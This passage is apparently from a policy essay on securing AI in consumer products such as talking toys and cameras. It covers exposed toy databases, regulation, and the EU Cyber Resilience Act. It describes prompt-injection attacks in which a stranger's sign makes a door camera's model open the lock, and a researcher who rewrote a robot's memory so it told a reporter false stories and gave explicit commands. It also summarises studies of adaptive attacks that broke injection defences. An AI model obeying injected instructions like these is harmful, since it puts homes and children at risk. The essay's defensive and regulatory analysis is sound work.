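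Bondu took the panel offline ten minutes after Margolis sent his report to the chief executive, and fixed the flaws by the next day. Its logs showed no intruder apart from the researchers. Thacker praised the company's response and some of its design decisions, such as deleting audio recordings automatically.

Miko's case came to light a month later. Staff of US senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn recorded the network traffic of a Miko 3, a small talking robot. According to *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*, from Blumenthal's office, they found that anyone could download what appeared to be all of the toys' spoken replies since December 2025, which often contained children's names. The senators called it a "basic cybersecurity lapse", and the company closed the database after receiving their letter on 11 February.

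Miko's chief executive denied that there had been a breach, saying that the company doesn't store recordings of children's voices and that no personal information was public. 700WLW's *AI Toy Maker Reportedly Exposed Thousands Of Responses To Children* reports that NBC News looked at the database and could follow conversations from the toy's responses alone.

Both cases were ordinary web security failures in which nobody jailbroke a language model or poisoned its training data. Bondu's toy used large models from OpenAI and Google, not a small one in the toy. A $120,000 laboratory test of those models would have missed the open panel, and an overseer who examined only the AI in a toy would have passed both products. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, nevertheless lists the Bondu case as an "AI incident" in a machine-written entry on its monitor, *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000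 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw*. People who count such entries to find out how often AI fails will therefore include some failures caused by faulty login pages.

The economic argument also doesn't fully explain these failures. In the invented example, each maker had to spend $30,000 on tests of its own product, which would include its websites and databases. Those tests pay for themselves if they reduce the chance of a breach by 3 percentage points. Checking who can log in to the administration panel costs far less, so a selfish but competent company would have done it. Inexperience and haste seem to explain Bondu's open panel better than a calculated decision to save money, and Thacker thought the company took security seriously once he had reported the flaw. A short list of basic requirements might help such a company more than the threat of a fine.

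Anderson was more pessimistic about testing in general. He imagined a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, and so has probably missed the one the attacker found. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 and 10%, which doesn't follow from his own assumptions.) If toys were like this, a maker could reasonably doubt that testing was worth anything, but Margolis found a flaw in half an hour. Finding the flaws that any competent tester would notice would improve security a lot, even if a determined attacker could still find others.

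What companies choose to test does seem to depend on incentives. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) points out that Bondu advertised 18 months of testing for its "safety and behavior systems" but did not mention security or privacy there. Parents can hear whether a toy swears, but they can't see the administration panel. Elsewhere on its website, Bondu promised "industry-standard safeguards such as encryption and secure authentication", and Hassan quoted this promise back to the company when she asked how it had tested security before release. A careful competitor could have made the same promise, and customers could not have told the two apart. Even Thacker, who looks for security flaws for a living, took the price and the certificates as good signs until someone tried the login.

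A flaw on a website can also let an attacker control the model. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (October 2026) summarised an investigation by The Verge. The researcher Sammy Azdoufal had gained access to 13 million conversations with Eiliko, a talking robot, and to more than 31,000 profiles of children. He could also rewrite a robot's memory. In one test, he remotely altered the memory of an Eiliko that a reporter had bought. The robot then told the reporter that a car crash had killed both parents, and it kept insisting that the Earth was flat. Some of the model's safeguards held, and it still warned against getting into a stranger's car, but in a later test it gave sexually explicit commands. Azdoufal said that an attacker could have made such changes to all 68,000 robots at once.

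### How companies say they test AI

Three careless robot makers don't show what the rest of the industry does. The closest thing to a broad survey is the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), which asked organisations whether they had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them. The share that said yes rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. The 64% consists of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that do so only once, which leaves roughly a third with no process.

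The increase is large, but the question was about tools that an organisation uses, not products that it sells. According to AB magazine (2026), the 804 respondents came from 92 countries and included academics, civil society and public-sector security leaders as well as executives. Having "a process" could mean anything from filling in a form to a month of test attacks by specialists. There seems to be no comparable survey of companies that build models into toys, cameras or appliances.

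The figures are still weak evidence that product makers would neglect security. An organisation that checks an AI tool before using it is mostly protecting itself, so Anderson's argument gives no reason to expect it to skip the check. If a third of organisations skip it anyway, it would be optimistic to expect better from makers whose customers bear most of the harm.

The evidence for toys is only indirect. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, reports that at least 28 AI chatbot toys were on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. Some of their makers may have tested the toys without publishing the results, but those tests would not help a parent choose among the 28.

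### Which makers have enough to lose

Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences as ways for markets to counter uncertainty about quality. A brand lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying from the company again, which makes a failure more expensive for the company.

In the toy example, a maker's size alone can make testing worthwhile. The maker loses $1 million on 200,000 toys, or $5 per toy. If the loss grows with sales while testing still costs $150,000, testing pays for any maker that sells more than 375,000 toys. A company with many other products has still more at stake. If it earns $200 million a year from them, a scandal that reduces those earnings by 1% costs it $2 million, which alone exceeds the $1.875 million threshold.

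Well-known companies do seem to be more careful. Mattel, the maker of Barbie, partnered with OpenAI in June 2025. After reports that other companies' AI toys had given children inappropriate answers, Mattel said it would not release a toy using OpenAI's technology that year, according to techyes. Apple added protections after RSAC's researchers got past the defences of its on-device model.

But reputation did not prevent earlier failures at established brands. Fortune (2016) covered security flaws in a Fisher-Price smart bear and mentioned others in Mattel's Hello Barbie and in products from VTech, a large maker of electronic toys. Customers can punish a company only for failures they hear about, and a company may reasonably expect most flaws to stay unknown.

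At the other end of the market, a brand may be worth almost nothing. A start-up with $500,000 can't lose more than that, however many children it harms, so testing would save it at most $40,000 in expected losses. A seller who can list the same toy under a new name next month has even less to lose. The case for external oversight is strongest for these makers, but they are also the hardest to find.

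### Incidents and denominators

The right comparison for a handful of exposed databases is the number of AI toy makers or product lines, since one open database exposes every toy connected to it. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of either. The Hastings Center's *AI Toy Story* puts sales of AI toys at about 42 million in a single year, but comparing the exposed databases with that number could make them look like bad luck.

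The known cases are also a poor sample. Thacker looked at Bondu because a neighbour asked him to, and Senate staff examined a Miko because the senators were already investigating toy makers. Researchers who find nothing rarely publish. So we can't conclude from these cases that most talking toys are insecure, or assume that all the unexamined ones are fine.

Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the US PIRG Education Fund tested seven chatbot toys and that two of them gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects. These failures involved the toys' content rather than their security. The sample is also so small that, even if PIRG had picked the toys at random, two failures would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 71%.

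The same kind of mistake has persisted for years, which is better evidence of a pattern. Schneier (2017), in *IoT Teddy Bear Leaked Personal Audio Recordings*, repeated a prediction that makers of connected devices would one day learn to make them secure by default, and agreed that they had not yet done so. Since then, Securelist's *An educational robot security research* has described flaws that let outsiders contact children through a robot built for video calls. Which?'s *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed* describes a laboratory taking control of a home robot's camera and microphone. Different companies made these products, in different years and with different technology, so the flaws are hard to attribute to one bad engineer.

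It is less clear how much harm the flaws cause. Bondu found no sign that a criminal had used its panel, and Which? reported a flaw that the maker then fixed. In the toy example, testing is worth its cost to society only if a breach would do at least $875,000 of damage to people other than the maker, or about $4.40 per toy sold. Mirai shows that outsiders can suffer serious losses from cheap devices. Nobody has yet shown the same for talking toys, where the harm would mostly be lost privacy and a risk to children that is hard to express in dollars. A laboratory could determine how common the flaws are by buying and testing a random sample of toys and publishing every result, good or bad.

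## What speaks for leaving security to the product makers?

Even if companies spend too little on security when nobody watches them, an outside overseer might not improve matters. It could misunderstand the product, test it against last year's attacks, drive small firms out of the market, or accept paperwork in place of real security. People who raise these objections often argue both that product makers should do the security work and that nobody outside the company should check it. It is easy to accept only the first claim. Most people, for example, want restaurants to clean their own kitchens and health inspectors to check them.

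### Who wants makers to govern themselves

Hardly anyone disputes that makers should do the security work. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a collaborative guide by security practitioners, explains that a company renting a model still has to secure its own application, the data it gives the model and the tools the model can use. A company that runs someone else's model on its own hardware also has to check the model file and keep it patched. CyberScoop's *Putting an end to the AI cyber responsibility turf wars*, an opinion piece by two security executives, advises companies never to trust a model "straight out of the box" and also calls for legislation.

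The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), an American trade body with over 1,200 member companies, comes closest to defending the second claim. Its AI policy summary encourages members to "self-regulate" using frameworks such as those of NIST, the US standards institute. *Comments of the Consumer Technology Association* (2025) proposed a safe harbor, under which the law would treat companies that follow NIST's frameworks as compliant. The amount of outside checking would depend on who verifies that companies follow them. CTA accepts outside testing as long as it is voluntary. Its 2026 agenda opposes "rigid technology and labeling mandates" but supports the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary American security label that involves outside laboratories.

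Other business groups take similar positions. In *CTEC 2025 Technology Priorities*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks governments to rely on existing laws and voluntary standards. The Information Technology Industry Council wants governments that insist on certification to at least consider vendors' own assessments, according to PubKGroup's *Big Tech Moves Against Certification as a Government Solution for Cybersecurity*.

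The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advises Congress to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal body to regulate AI. The framework is not binding, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out. It also isn't a plan for self-governance, because existing regulators are outside the companies they oversee, just as a new one would be.

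So these organisations mostly object to checks that are compulsory, new or duplicated, and few of them argue that no outsider should ever look.

### Only the maker knows what the model can reach

A laboratory that tested only the model would give the same mark to a kitchen radio and the front-door camera described earlier if both ran the same small model. Yet a stranger who takes control of the radio's model may do nothing worse than change the station, while one who takes control of the camera's model can enter the house.

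Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, go further and argue that context determines whether an instruction is an attack. "Let the plumber in at three" is a legitimate request if the owner types it into the app, but a prompt injection if a visitor holds it up on a card. To tell the two apart, a tester has to know what the user asked for and which sources the product trusts.

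The maker also controls the most useful defences. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never fully resist prompt injection because they don't separate instructions from data. It therefore recommends limiting the damage with ordinary code. One simple rule is that a model reading somebody's content should have only that person's privileges. A camera reading a stranger's sign then couldn't open the lock, because the stranger isn't allowed to. Only the maker can build this rule into the camera.

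An experiment supports this advice. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned from its failures and made more than 20,000 attempts against nine sets of defences. It eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The only one that worked was a filter in the application's own code, which checked each answer before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But the attacker was trying to extract planted secrets, which code can easily recognise, whereas a toy maker couldn't write such a simple filter for everything a child shouldn't hear.

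All this is a good reason for the maker to do the work, but not for it to keep the results to itself, since an overseer can ask the maker to explain the product. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes how the US government did this with chemical facilities. It set 18 security goals, each facility proposed its own way of meeting them, and inspectors reviewed the plans. A fence might suit a factory but not an open university campus where one building holds dangerous chemicals. A camera maker could similarly show an inspector what its model can access and what stops a stranger from using it.

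Reviewing security plans takes skill, and two inspectors may disagree about what is good enough. But some requirements apply regardless of context. A factory-set password that is the same on every unit is a bad idea in any camera, and so is an administration panel that anyone with a Google account can log in to.

The argument from context does count heavily against rules based only on the model. To illustrate how a law might work, RAND's researchers sort AI developers into tiers by the amount of computation they use in training. Those below 10²³ operations would only have to register their models, meet basic standards and certify themselves, while those above would face yearly audits. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. With 9 trillion tokens, a model with 1 billion parameters needs about 5.4 × 10²² operations and falls in the bottom tier, while one with 3 billion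 needs about 1.6 × 10²³ and falls in the middle tier. These figures are the same whether the model controls a radio or a lock. RAND designed the tiers for developers of advanced models, and they would be a poor guide to household products.

### Attacks change quickly, and nobody can measure resistance to them

Rules can become outdated. An independent review that Mitch and colleagues cite found that the US government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical facilities in more than a decade, and some facilities considered it irrelevant. CTA says the approval process for AI tools that track food was designed for systems that don't change, and asks regulators not to require full re-approval for every improved algorithm. Requiring re-approval for camera updates could delay one that fixes a security flaw.

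Even an up-to-date overseer would lack a reliable test. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that simple filters called firewalls could score perfectly on every public benchmark for prompt injection, but it also presented a stronger attack that bypassed all existing defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used a model with 4 billion parameters, small enough for a consumer product. Several defences stopped most attacks from a fixed list, but an attacker who could revise the text after seeing the results succeeded up to 50% of the time.

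The score also depends on how much effort the tester allows the attacker, so a certificate could accurately report different scores for the same model. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could send it 150 queries, and 66% when the attacker had the largest budget in the study.

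Published figures are also hard to compare. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) broke 12 recently proposed defences and noted that their inventors had no common procedure for evaluating them. Chang and colleagues examined nine benchmarks and found that most tested a narrow range of attacks, typically a single visible instruction in plain language. One benchmark contains 208,095 attacks but only four scenarios. When they classified attacks by nine yes-or-no properties, 19 of the 144 possible pairs of answers appeared in none of the benchmarks. They then rewrote 40 attacks that had all failed against an undefended model, and some of the new versions succeeded.

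An official label saying that a camera "resists prompt injection" would certify something nobody can measure. David C warns buyers about any product that claims to stop such attacks, and an official label with the same claim would deserve the same suspicion. It could even do harm if customers trusted it and the maker stopped looking for flaws.

But if no laboratory can show that the camera is secure, the maker's engineers can't either, and leaving security to them only makes the uncertainty less visible. An overseer could check facts that are easier to establish, such as whether the model can open the lock without the owner's confirmation, whether the camera receives updates, and whether anyone at the company reads reports of flaws.

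A certificate could also come with a narrower guarantee. OWASP AI Exchange recommends recording the model version, the configuration and the assumed threat with every test result, because a test shows how a system behaved but doesn't prove that it is correct. Rules that set goals instead of naming techniques should also last longer, although somebody still has to maintain them. The neglected guidance for chemical facilities was part of a system of such rules.

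### Compliance costs more for small firms

Suppose a rule requires testing and documentation that cost $50,000 for a camera design, no matter how many cameras are sold. A company that sells 200,000 cameras pays 25 cents per camera, and one that sells 2,000 pays $25, so the large company might welcome the rule.

Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict standards may favour rich companies, keep small ones out of the market and slow innovation even among the rich ones. They found some evidence of this in American defence contracting. Many firms there, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, report that security rules are a significant barrier, and some small businesses give up defence work.

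CTA, which says 80% of its members are start-ups or small and mid-sized companies, makes the same point about state AI laws. In a statement welcoming the White House's framework, CTA (2026) said that a patchwork of laws "hits startups and small businesses the hardest" and called for "one rulebook" for the whole country. That is a good argument against fifty sets of rules, but not against a single national set.

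Volunteers had a stronger complaint about the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products and software that the European Union was drafting in 2023. The Python Software Foundation, which looks after a programming language that much AI software uses, warned that it could become liable for any product containing Python code, though it earned nothing from those products. According to ADMIN Magazine's *Cyber Resilience Act Poses Risk to Open Source Projects*, the foundation said the potential costs would make it impossible to keep offering Python to the European public. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open Source and the Cyber Resilience Act*, an open letter with eleven other organisations, called the draft an "unnecessary economic and technological risk". A camera maker that depends on free software would also have suffered if the volunteers had withdrawn that software.

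The EU corrected a badly aimed rule in the draft Cyber Resilience Act after open source foundations objected to it. TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU's Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the foundations helped to create a separate category, "open source stewards", for those who support open source software without a financial incentive. Seven foundations, including Python's and Eclipse, then agreed to write common specifications for secure development, which helped to put the corrected rule into practice.

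Small companies that sell products are a harder case than volunteers who write code, because a company that sells a product containing volunteers' code can take on the duty for them. A government can give small companies lighter duties, but a hijacked camera is equally useful to an attacker whoever made it, and an exemption would cover many of the companies with the least to lose from a breach. Paying part of small companies' costs would avoid this problem. The US government already offers small defence contractors free counselling and training where it can't relax the requirements.

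Linux Foundation's *Unaware and Uncertain* found that manufacturers preparing for the Act were mainly concerned about its legal complexity and about the safety of components from suppliers and open-source projects. A simpler law would help with the complexity, but the concern about safety is a reason to want more checking of those components.

### Overseers can be weak, slow or captured

A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies under rigid rules may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume that they are secure once they have completed the list. The inspectors can fall short as well:

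- American health privacy law covers more than a million organisations. The office that enforces it lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 and at one point had 60, or about one for every 17,000 organisations.
- In the payment card industry, some of the scanning tools used to check companies missed known flaws. Some companies received certificates despite serious weaknesses.
- The programme that approves cloud services for the US government took so long that some agencies used services it hadn't approved.

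There is less evidence of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it is supposed to check. The nearest example in the RAND study is an electricity industry group that wrote security standards but left out some recommended practices. The omissions could reflect capture, or just a disagreement about which practices were worth the money. RAND's researchers also expect an industry body for AI security to set weaker standards, because strict ones would discourage companies from joining.

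An overseer completely captured by the makers would let them do as they please, just as they could with no overseer. It could also make matters worse by giving customers false confidence or by writing rules that only its favourite companies can meet. Both dangers are reasons to keep an overseer independent of the makers, and a maker that checks only itself lacks that independence.

The RAND study also contains good evidence that self-reporting works less well than even patchy inspection. For years the US health department relied mainly on organisations' own assessments. When it began to audit a sample, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Audits in 2019 found similar problems among Department of Defense contractors who vouched for their own security. Some did not use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof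 of identity at login, and some managed known flaws badly. The department now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment. These audits measured whether organisations followed the rules, not how often attackers broke in. The effect of outside rules on consumer devices needs separate evidence.

### RAND's verdict on self-regulation

Mitch and colleagues compared four ways to improve security at companies that develop the most advanced AI models. They studied oversight in other American industries and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and the security profession. These are their ratings:

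| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Approval as a condition of selling to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Voluntary certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The researchers think the main advantage of self-regulation is that it avoids any risk of stifling innovation. They also suggest that voluntary approaches may be appropriate if the risks turn out to be moderate. Self-regulation still scores low because it relies on market forces, so the researchers expect some companies to do much more than others. The scores are judgements rather than measurements. There is too little public data on how secure companies are under each system, and the researchers could not determine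 which system works best.

The ratings don't fully apply to consumer products. The argument that developers will protect themselves depends on their having money, expertise and valuable models, and a small toy company may have none of these. On the other hand, RAND's researchers justify strict government control mainly by the possibility of catastrophe, which a small model in a doorbell is unlikely to cause. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so a regulator could get to know each of them. Far more companies make connected products, so their overseer would probably have to audit a sample and follow up complaints, as the American health department does.

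## Can product regulators oversee embedded AI?

In Europe, most makers of products such as toys, toasters and phone chargers declare for themselves that their products meet the rules. Public authorities then check samples of the products on sale and respond to complaints. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) extends this system to digital security. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, whether or not a product contains AI, so the Act will test how well ordinary product regulators can oversee small models.

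Until then, makers of many wireless products must follow an older EU law on radio equipment, which has included some security requirements since August 2025. The Act includes all of these requirements and adds many more.

### Which products need an outside check

The Act covers hardware and software whose expected use includes a direct or indirect data connection to another device or a network, such as a camera on the home wifi or a toy that connects only to a phone. It does not cover a toy that contains a small model but has no data connection. This gap is less alarming because an attacker would have to be near the toy. The Act also excludes medical devices and cars because they have their own security rules.

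Before selling a product, the maker must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the legal requirements. The product's class determines who may do the assessment. Some classes need a notified body, a testing organisation that a national government has authorised for this work.

| Class | Examples | Who checks before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Not listed | Phones, talking fridges, robot vacuum cleaners | The maker |
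| Important, class I | Home voice assistants, smart locks, security cameras, baby monitors, internet-connected talking toys, health trackers, children's wearables | The maker if it fully follows recognised standards, otherwise a notified body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, tamper-resistant chips | A notified body or a European certification scheme |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | A European certification scheme if the Commission requires one, otherwise as in class II |

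Annex III of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which lists important products, puts front-door cameras and most talking toys in class I. Their makers may assess their own products only if they have fully applied European standards that the Commission has recognised, or an equivalent that the Act accepts. Otherwise, an outside assessor, called a notified body, must examine the product. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent guide to the Act, gives 31 December 2026 as the deadline for product-specific standards. If the committees writing them finish late, more toys will need an outside assessment.

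A product's class depends on its core function. A fridge with a voice assistant counts as a fridge, so its maker may assess it without an outside assessor, even if a standalone assistant running the same model would be in class I. Phones aren't on the list either, although many of them contain a language model. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, each product has one core function, which the maker names in its documentation. A company that sells a talking robot as a companion for the whole family might therefore argue that it isn't a toy.

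### What the Act requires

The European Union lists 13 security properties in Annex I without prescribing techniques. The maker assesses the risks, decides which properties are relevant, and has to justify any that it leaves out. Several of them correspond to failures described earlier:

- Products must have secure settings from the start and do as little harm as possible to other people's networks. The cameras that Mirai hijacked would have failed on both counts.
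- Products must keep out unauthorised people and protect stored data. Bondu's open administration panel did neither.
- Makers must limit the ways into a product and the damage an attacker can do. This matches David C's advice to restrict what a language model can do.
- Products must record important internal activity, although the owner can switch this off. An investigator could use such a record to reconstruct an attack on an offline device.
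- Owners must be able to erase all their data easily, so that a second-hand buyer can't read old prompts.

Annex I also sets out what makers have to do after the sale. They must test their products regularly, accept reports of flaws from outsiders, fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally supply the updates free of charge.

These duties last for the support period, which must reflect how long people are expected to use the product. The minimum is five years, unless the expected use is shorter. The maker of a toy for three-year-olds might offer only two years of updates, arguing that children lose interest by then, even if a younger brother later inherits the toy. Makers may also consider how long their suppliers support the main components, which presumably include the model. They must tell buyers the month and year support ends. Authorities will monitor the support periods makers choose,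 and the Commission can set a minimum for a whole product category if those periods are too short.

### A talking bear goes through the procedure

Suppose a company with 20 employees wants to sell a talking toy bear in Europe in 2028. A small open model in the bear handles simple conversation. A speech recognition model on the company's own servers turns the child's words into text, and a large model that the company rents from a supplier answers harder questions. Parents control the bear with a phone app.

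1. The company works out what belongs to the product. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), in its draft version, treats a fitness wearable and the app it needs as one product, so the bear and its app would probably be one too.
2. It writes a risk assessment covering who could reach the bear, what they could make it do, and how long children will use it.
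3. It checks the components it did not make, including the open model.
4. It compiles the technical documentation, which includes the design, the test reports and a software bill of materials, a list of the software components in the product. A company this small may use a simplified form.
5. If it has fully applied the relevant standards, it may assess the bear itself. Otherwise it applies to a notified body of its choice, which studies the documents, tests samples and issues or refuses a certificate.
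6. It signs a declaration that the bear meets the requirements and puts the CE mark on it.

A parent usually can't tell from the CE mark alone whether an outsider tested the bear. The company has to name any notified body in its declaration, but the test report stays confidential unless the company agrees to release it.

The exemption for older products applies to each individual bear rather than to the design. If the company first supplied one bear for sale on 10 December 2027 and an identical one two days later, only the second would have to meet the new requirements, unless the company later made a "substantial modification" to the first.

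CTA worries that regulators will delay updates by demanding new approvals. The Act mostly avoids this, because a security update that leaves the product's purpose unchanged doesn't normally count as a substantial modification. A new feature can count if it adds a risk that the maker didn't foresee in its first assessment. The law firm CMS considers fine-tuning a strong sign of substantial modification, but according to cyberresilienceact.eu, the test is the change in risk, not the size of the change. A maker could therefore plan for a replacement model in its first assessment and perhaps avoid a second assessment. An inspector would still need to check that the replacement behaves as the maker predicted.

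### Three places for the model

The bear's three models have different positions in law:

| Where the model runs | How the Act treats it | What the bear's maker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| In the bear | As a component | Check it before use and deal with any vulnerabilities |
| On the maker's servers | As remote data processing, which is part of the product | Meet the security requirements there too |
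| On a supplier's servers | Usually as an outside service | Assess the risks of depending on it and secure the connection |

The European Union suggests that manufacturers check components by looking for a CE mark, reviewing the history of security updates, searching public vulnerability databases, or running more tests. The first three checks work better for ordinary software than for an open model. A free model may have no CE mark, its developer may release new versions instead of fixing old ones, and a general tendency to obey hidden instructions is unlikely to be listed in a database. So the maker of the bear may have to test the model, which is the check it is least likely to do well.

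Some checks are easier, such as scanning model files for ordinary malware. CMS reports that researchers found around 100 models on a large public repository that run malicious code as soon as someone loads them. A scanner can often find this code, although attackers have already evaded the repository's scanners by using an unusual compression format. The repository's scanning partner also reported about 350,000 unsafe or suspicious findings, but without the number of models scanned, it is hard to tell how common the problem is.

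The developer of a free open model probably has few duties under the Act, because the European Union's rules don't treat free and open-source software as being on the market if its developer doesn't earn money from it. A developer might also argue that a file of weights isn't software, because the Act defines software as computer code and weights are numbers. The European Commission's draft describes computer code as instructions for a processor or statements in a programming language. The argument wouldn't help the bear's maker, because the requirements apply to the whole bear. In CMS's view, a company that sells a product containing an AI model under its own name is the manufacturer, whether it rents the model or downloads it.

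A model on the maker's servers counts as part of the bear if the bear needs it to perform a function and the maker developed the software or was responsible for its development. This rule should cover many of the failures researchers have found in talking toys, because those failures were on servers. Bondu's panel is less clearly covered. The Act doesn't regulate a company's whole internal network, so a lawyer might call the panel an office tool, but it controlled the toys' software, so excluding it would be strange.

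The rented model usually isn't part of the product, because the supplier developed it independently. Thomas Murray, a risk consultancy, explains that the Commission's guidance distinguishes remote processing that is part of the product from other companies' services, on which the maker must carry out due diligence. A toy inspector can therefore question the bear's maker about the supplier but can't use the Act to inspect the supplier's model. CMS warns that a supplier's update can change a product's security overnight, so the bear could be running a different model the day after it passes its assessment.

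### Must makers fix prompt injection?

The European Union defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A front-door camera that unlocks the door when a stranger holds up a sign fits this definition.

But the Act also bans the sale of products with known vulnerabilities that an attacker could use in practice. Security engineers know that language models can follow hidden instructions, and David C doubts that anyone can fully prevent this. If this weakness alone counted as such a vulnerability, nobody could legally sell a product whose model reads text from strangers.

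A more sensible question is what an attacker can do with the whole product. If the camera's ordinary code never lets the model open the lock without the owner's confirmation, the door stays shut even if the model obeys the sign. If the door opens, the maker has to fix the flaw, which it can do by removing the model's control of the lock. The Act's wording supports this reading, because it defines vulnerabilities as flaws of a product and requires an "appropriate" level of security based on the risks. CMS also treats prompt injection through documents, emails or web pages as a vulnerability that typically arises when a company builds a model into its product.

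It is less clear whether the law covers jailbreaks. Annex I requires protection against changes to commands and programs that the user hasn't authorised. An adult who gets his own toy bear to swear has presumably authorised the change, but he hasn't if a stranger does it over the internet. If a child gets a dangerous answer by accident, that is a safety problem, which other product laws may cover.

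The final guidance that the Commission approved on 27 July 2026 might have settled these questions. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that the guidance isn't binding but that inspectors and notified bodies are expected to consult it. The March draft has a section on known exploitable vulnerabilities but none on AI. Its worked examples of remote processing are a banking app, a thermostat, an e-reader, an industrial robot and a mobile network, and it leaves the relationship with the EU's AI Act to possible later guidance. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reported in September that more guidance may follow for makers that are also subject to other EU product laws. Only the EU's Court of Justice can decide what the Cyber Resilience Act means, and only after somebody brings a case.

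### Inspections and fines

Each EU country must appoint at least one market surveillance authority to check products on sale. An authority must investigate a product if it has good reason to think the product poses a significant cybersecurity risk. It might learn of the risk through a complaint from a parent or a researcher, or through a maker's report of an attack. Since September 2026, makers have had to send these reports within 24 hours.

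Inspectors in the European Union can demand a maker's internal documents and order it to repair, withdraw or recall a product. If the maker doesn't comply, inspectors can remove the product from their national market. Other EU countries then have to restrict it too, unless one of them or the European Commission objects within three months. The EU also requires authorities to carry out sweeps, in which inspectors in several countries check the same kind of product at the same time. Inspectors can buy the products under a false identity, so the maker can't send them a specially prepared sample.

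Authorities also have power over products that meet all the requirements. If such a product still poses a significant cybersecurity risk and endangers people's health or safety, they must make the company reduce the risk or take the product off the market. This could be useful for AI, because an inspector who finds a dangerous way to manipulate the bear's model could act even if the standards didn't mention that kind of attack.

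A maker that breaks the security requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for misleading an inspector is €5 million or 1% of turnover. Authorities must consider the company's size when setting a fine, so a small toy maker would normally pay far less than the maximum.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure and, where appropriate, protected against poisoned training data, tampered models and deceptive inputs. All of these attacks are relevant to small models, but few consumer products are likely to count as high-risk.

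AI in a product is high-risk if it performs a safety function or is itself the product, and if certain EU product laws cover the product and require an outside assessment. Some uses can also make AI high-risk, such as recruitment or recognising emotions from people's faces or voices. A toy bear that only chats probably wouldn't qualify, but one that infers a child's mood from their voice might.

A high-risk product that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act satisfies the security part of Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and its declaration of conformity shows this. The maker's risk assessment must then consider attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning. The authorities that enforce the AI Act take over the inspections. An important product that needs a security check by a notified body under the Cyber Resilience Act still needs one.

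An amendment has delayed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as emotion recognition and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The delay matters little to the security of most connected products, because the Cyber Resilience Act's own requirements start on 11 December 2027. It matters more for medical devices, which that Act doesn't cover, although they already have security rules.

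### Why compute thresholds miss small models

The AI Act also regulates the developers of general-purpose models, but it requires security measures only for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 5 billion parameters would have to be trained on about 333 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. Llama 3.2 3B was trained on 9 trillion. California's 2025 law on advanced AI has a threshold ten times higher.

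Lowering the threshold enough to include small models would also bring in an enormous number of research models and other systems that nobody sells to consumers. A lower threshold would still measure the wrong thing, as RAND's tiers would. A distilled model, for example, can acquire abilities from a larger one with relatively little training of its own.

Legislators deliberately chose the thresholds to identify models that might be capable of causing a catastrophe. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking into account how many people use it, but only if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. So small models in products fall mostly under product law.

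### Britain's three duties

Britain has chosen a much shorter set of rules. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, in force since 29 April 2024, gives makers of connected consumer products three main security duties:

- Every product must have its own password or let the user choose one, so makers can't use the same easily guessed password on every unit.
- Makers must publish a way to report security flaws and say when people who report one will hear back.
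- Makers must publish the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. The law doesn't say how long this period has to be.

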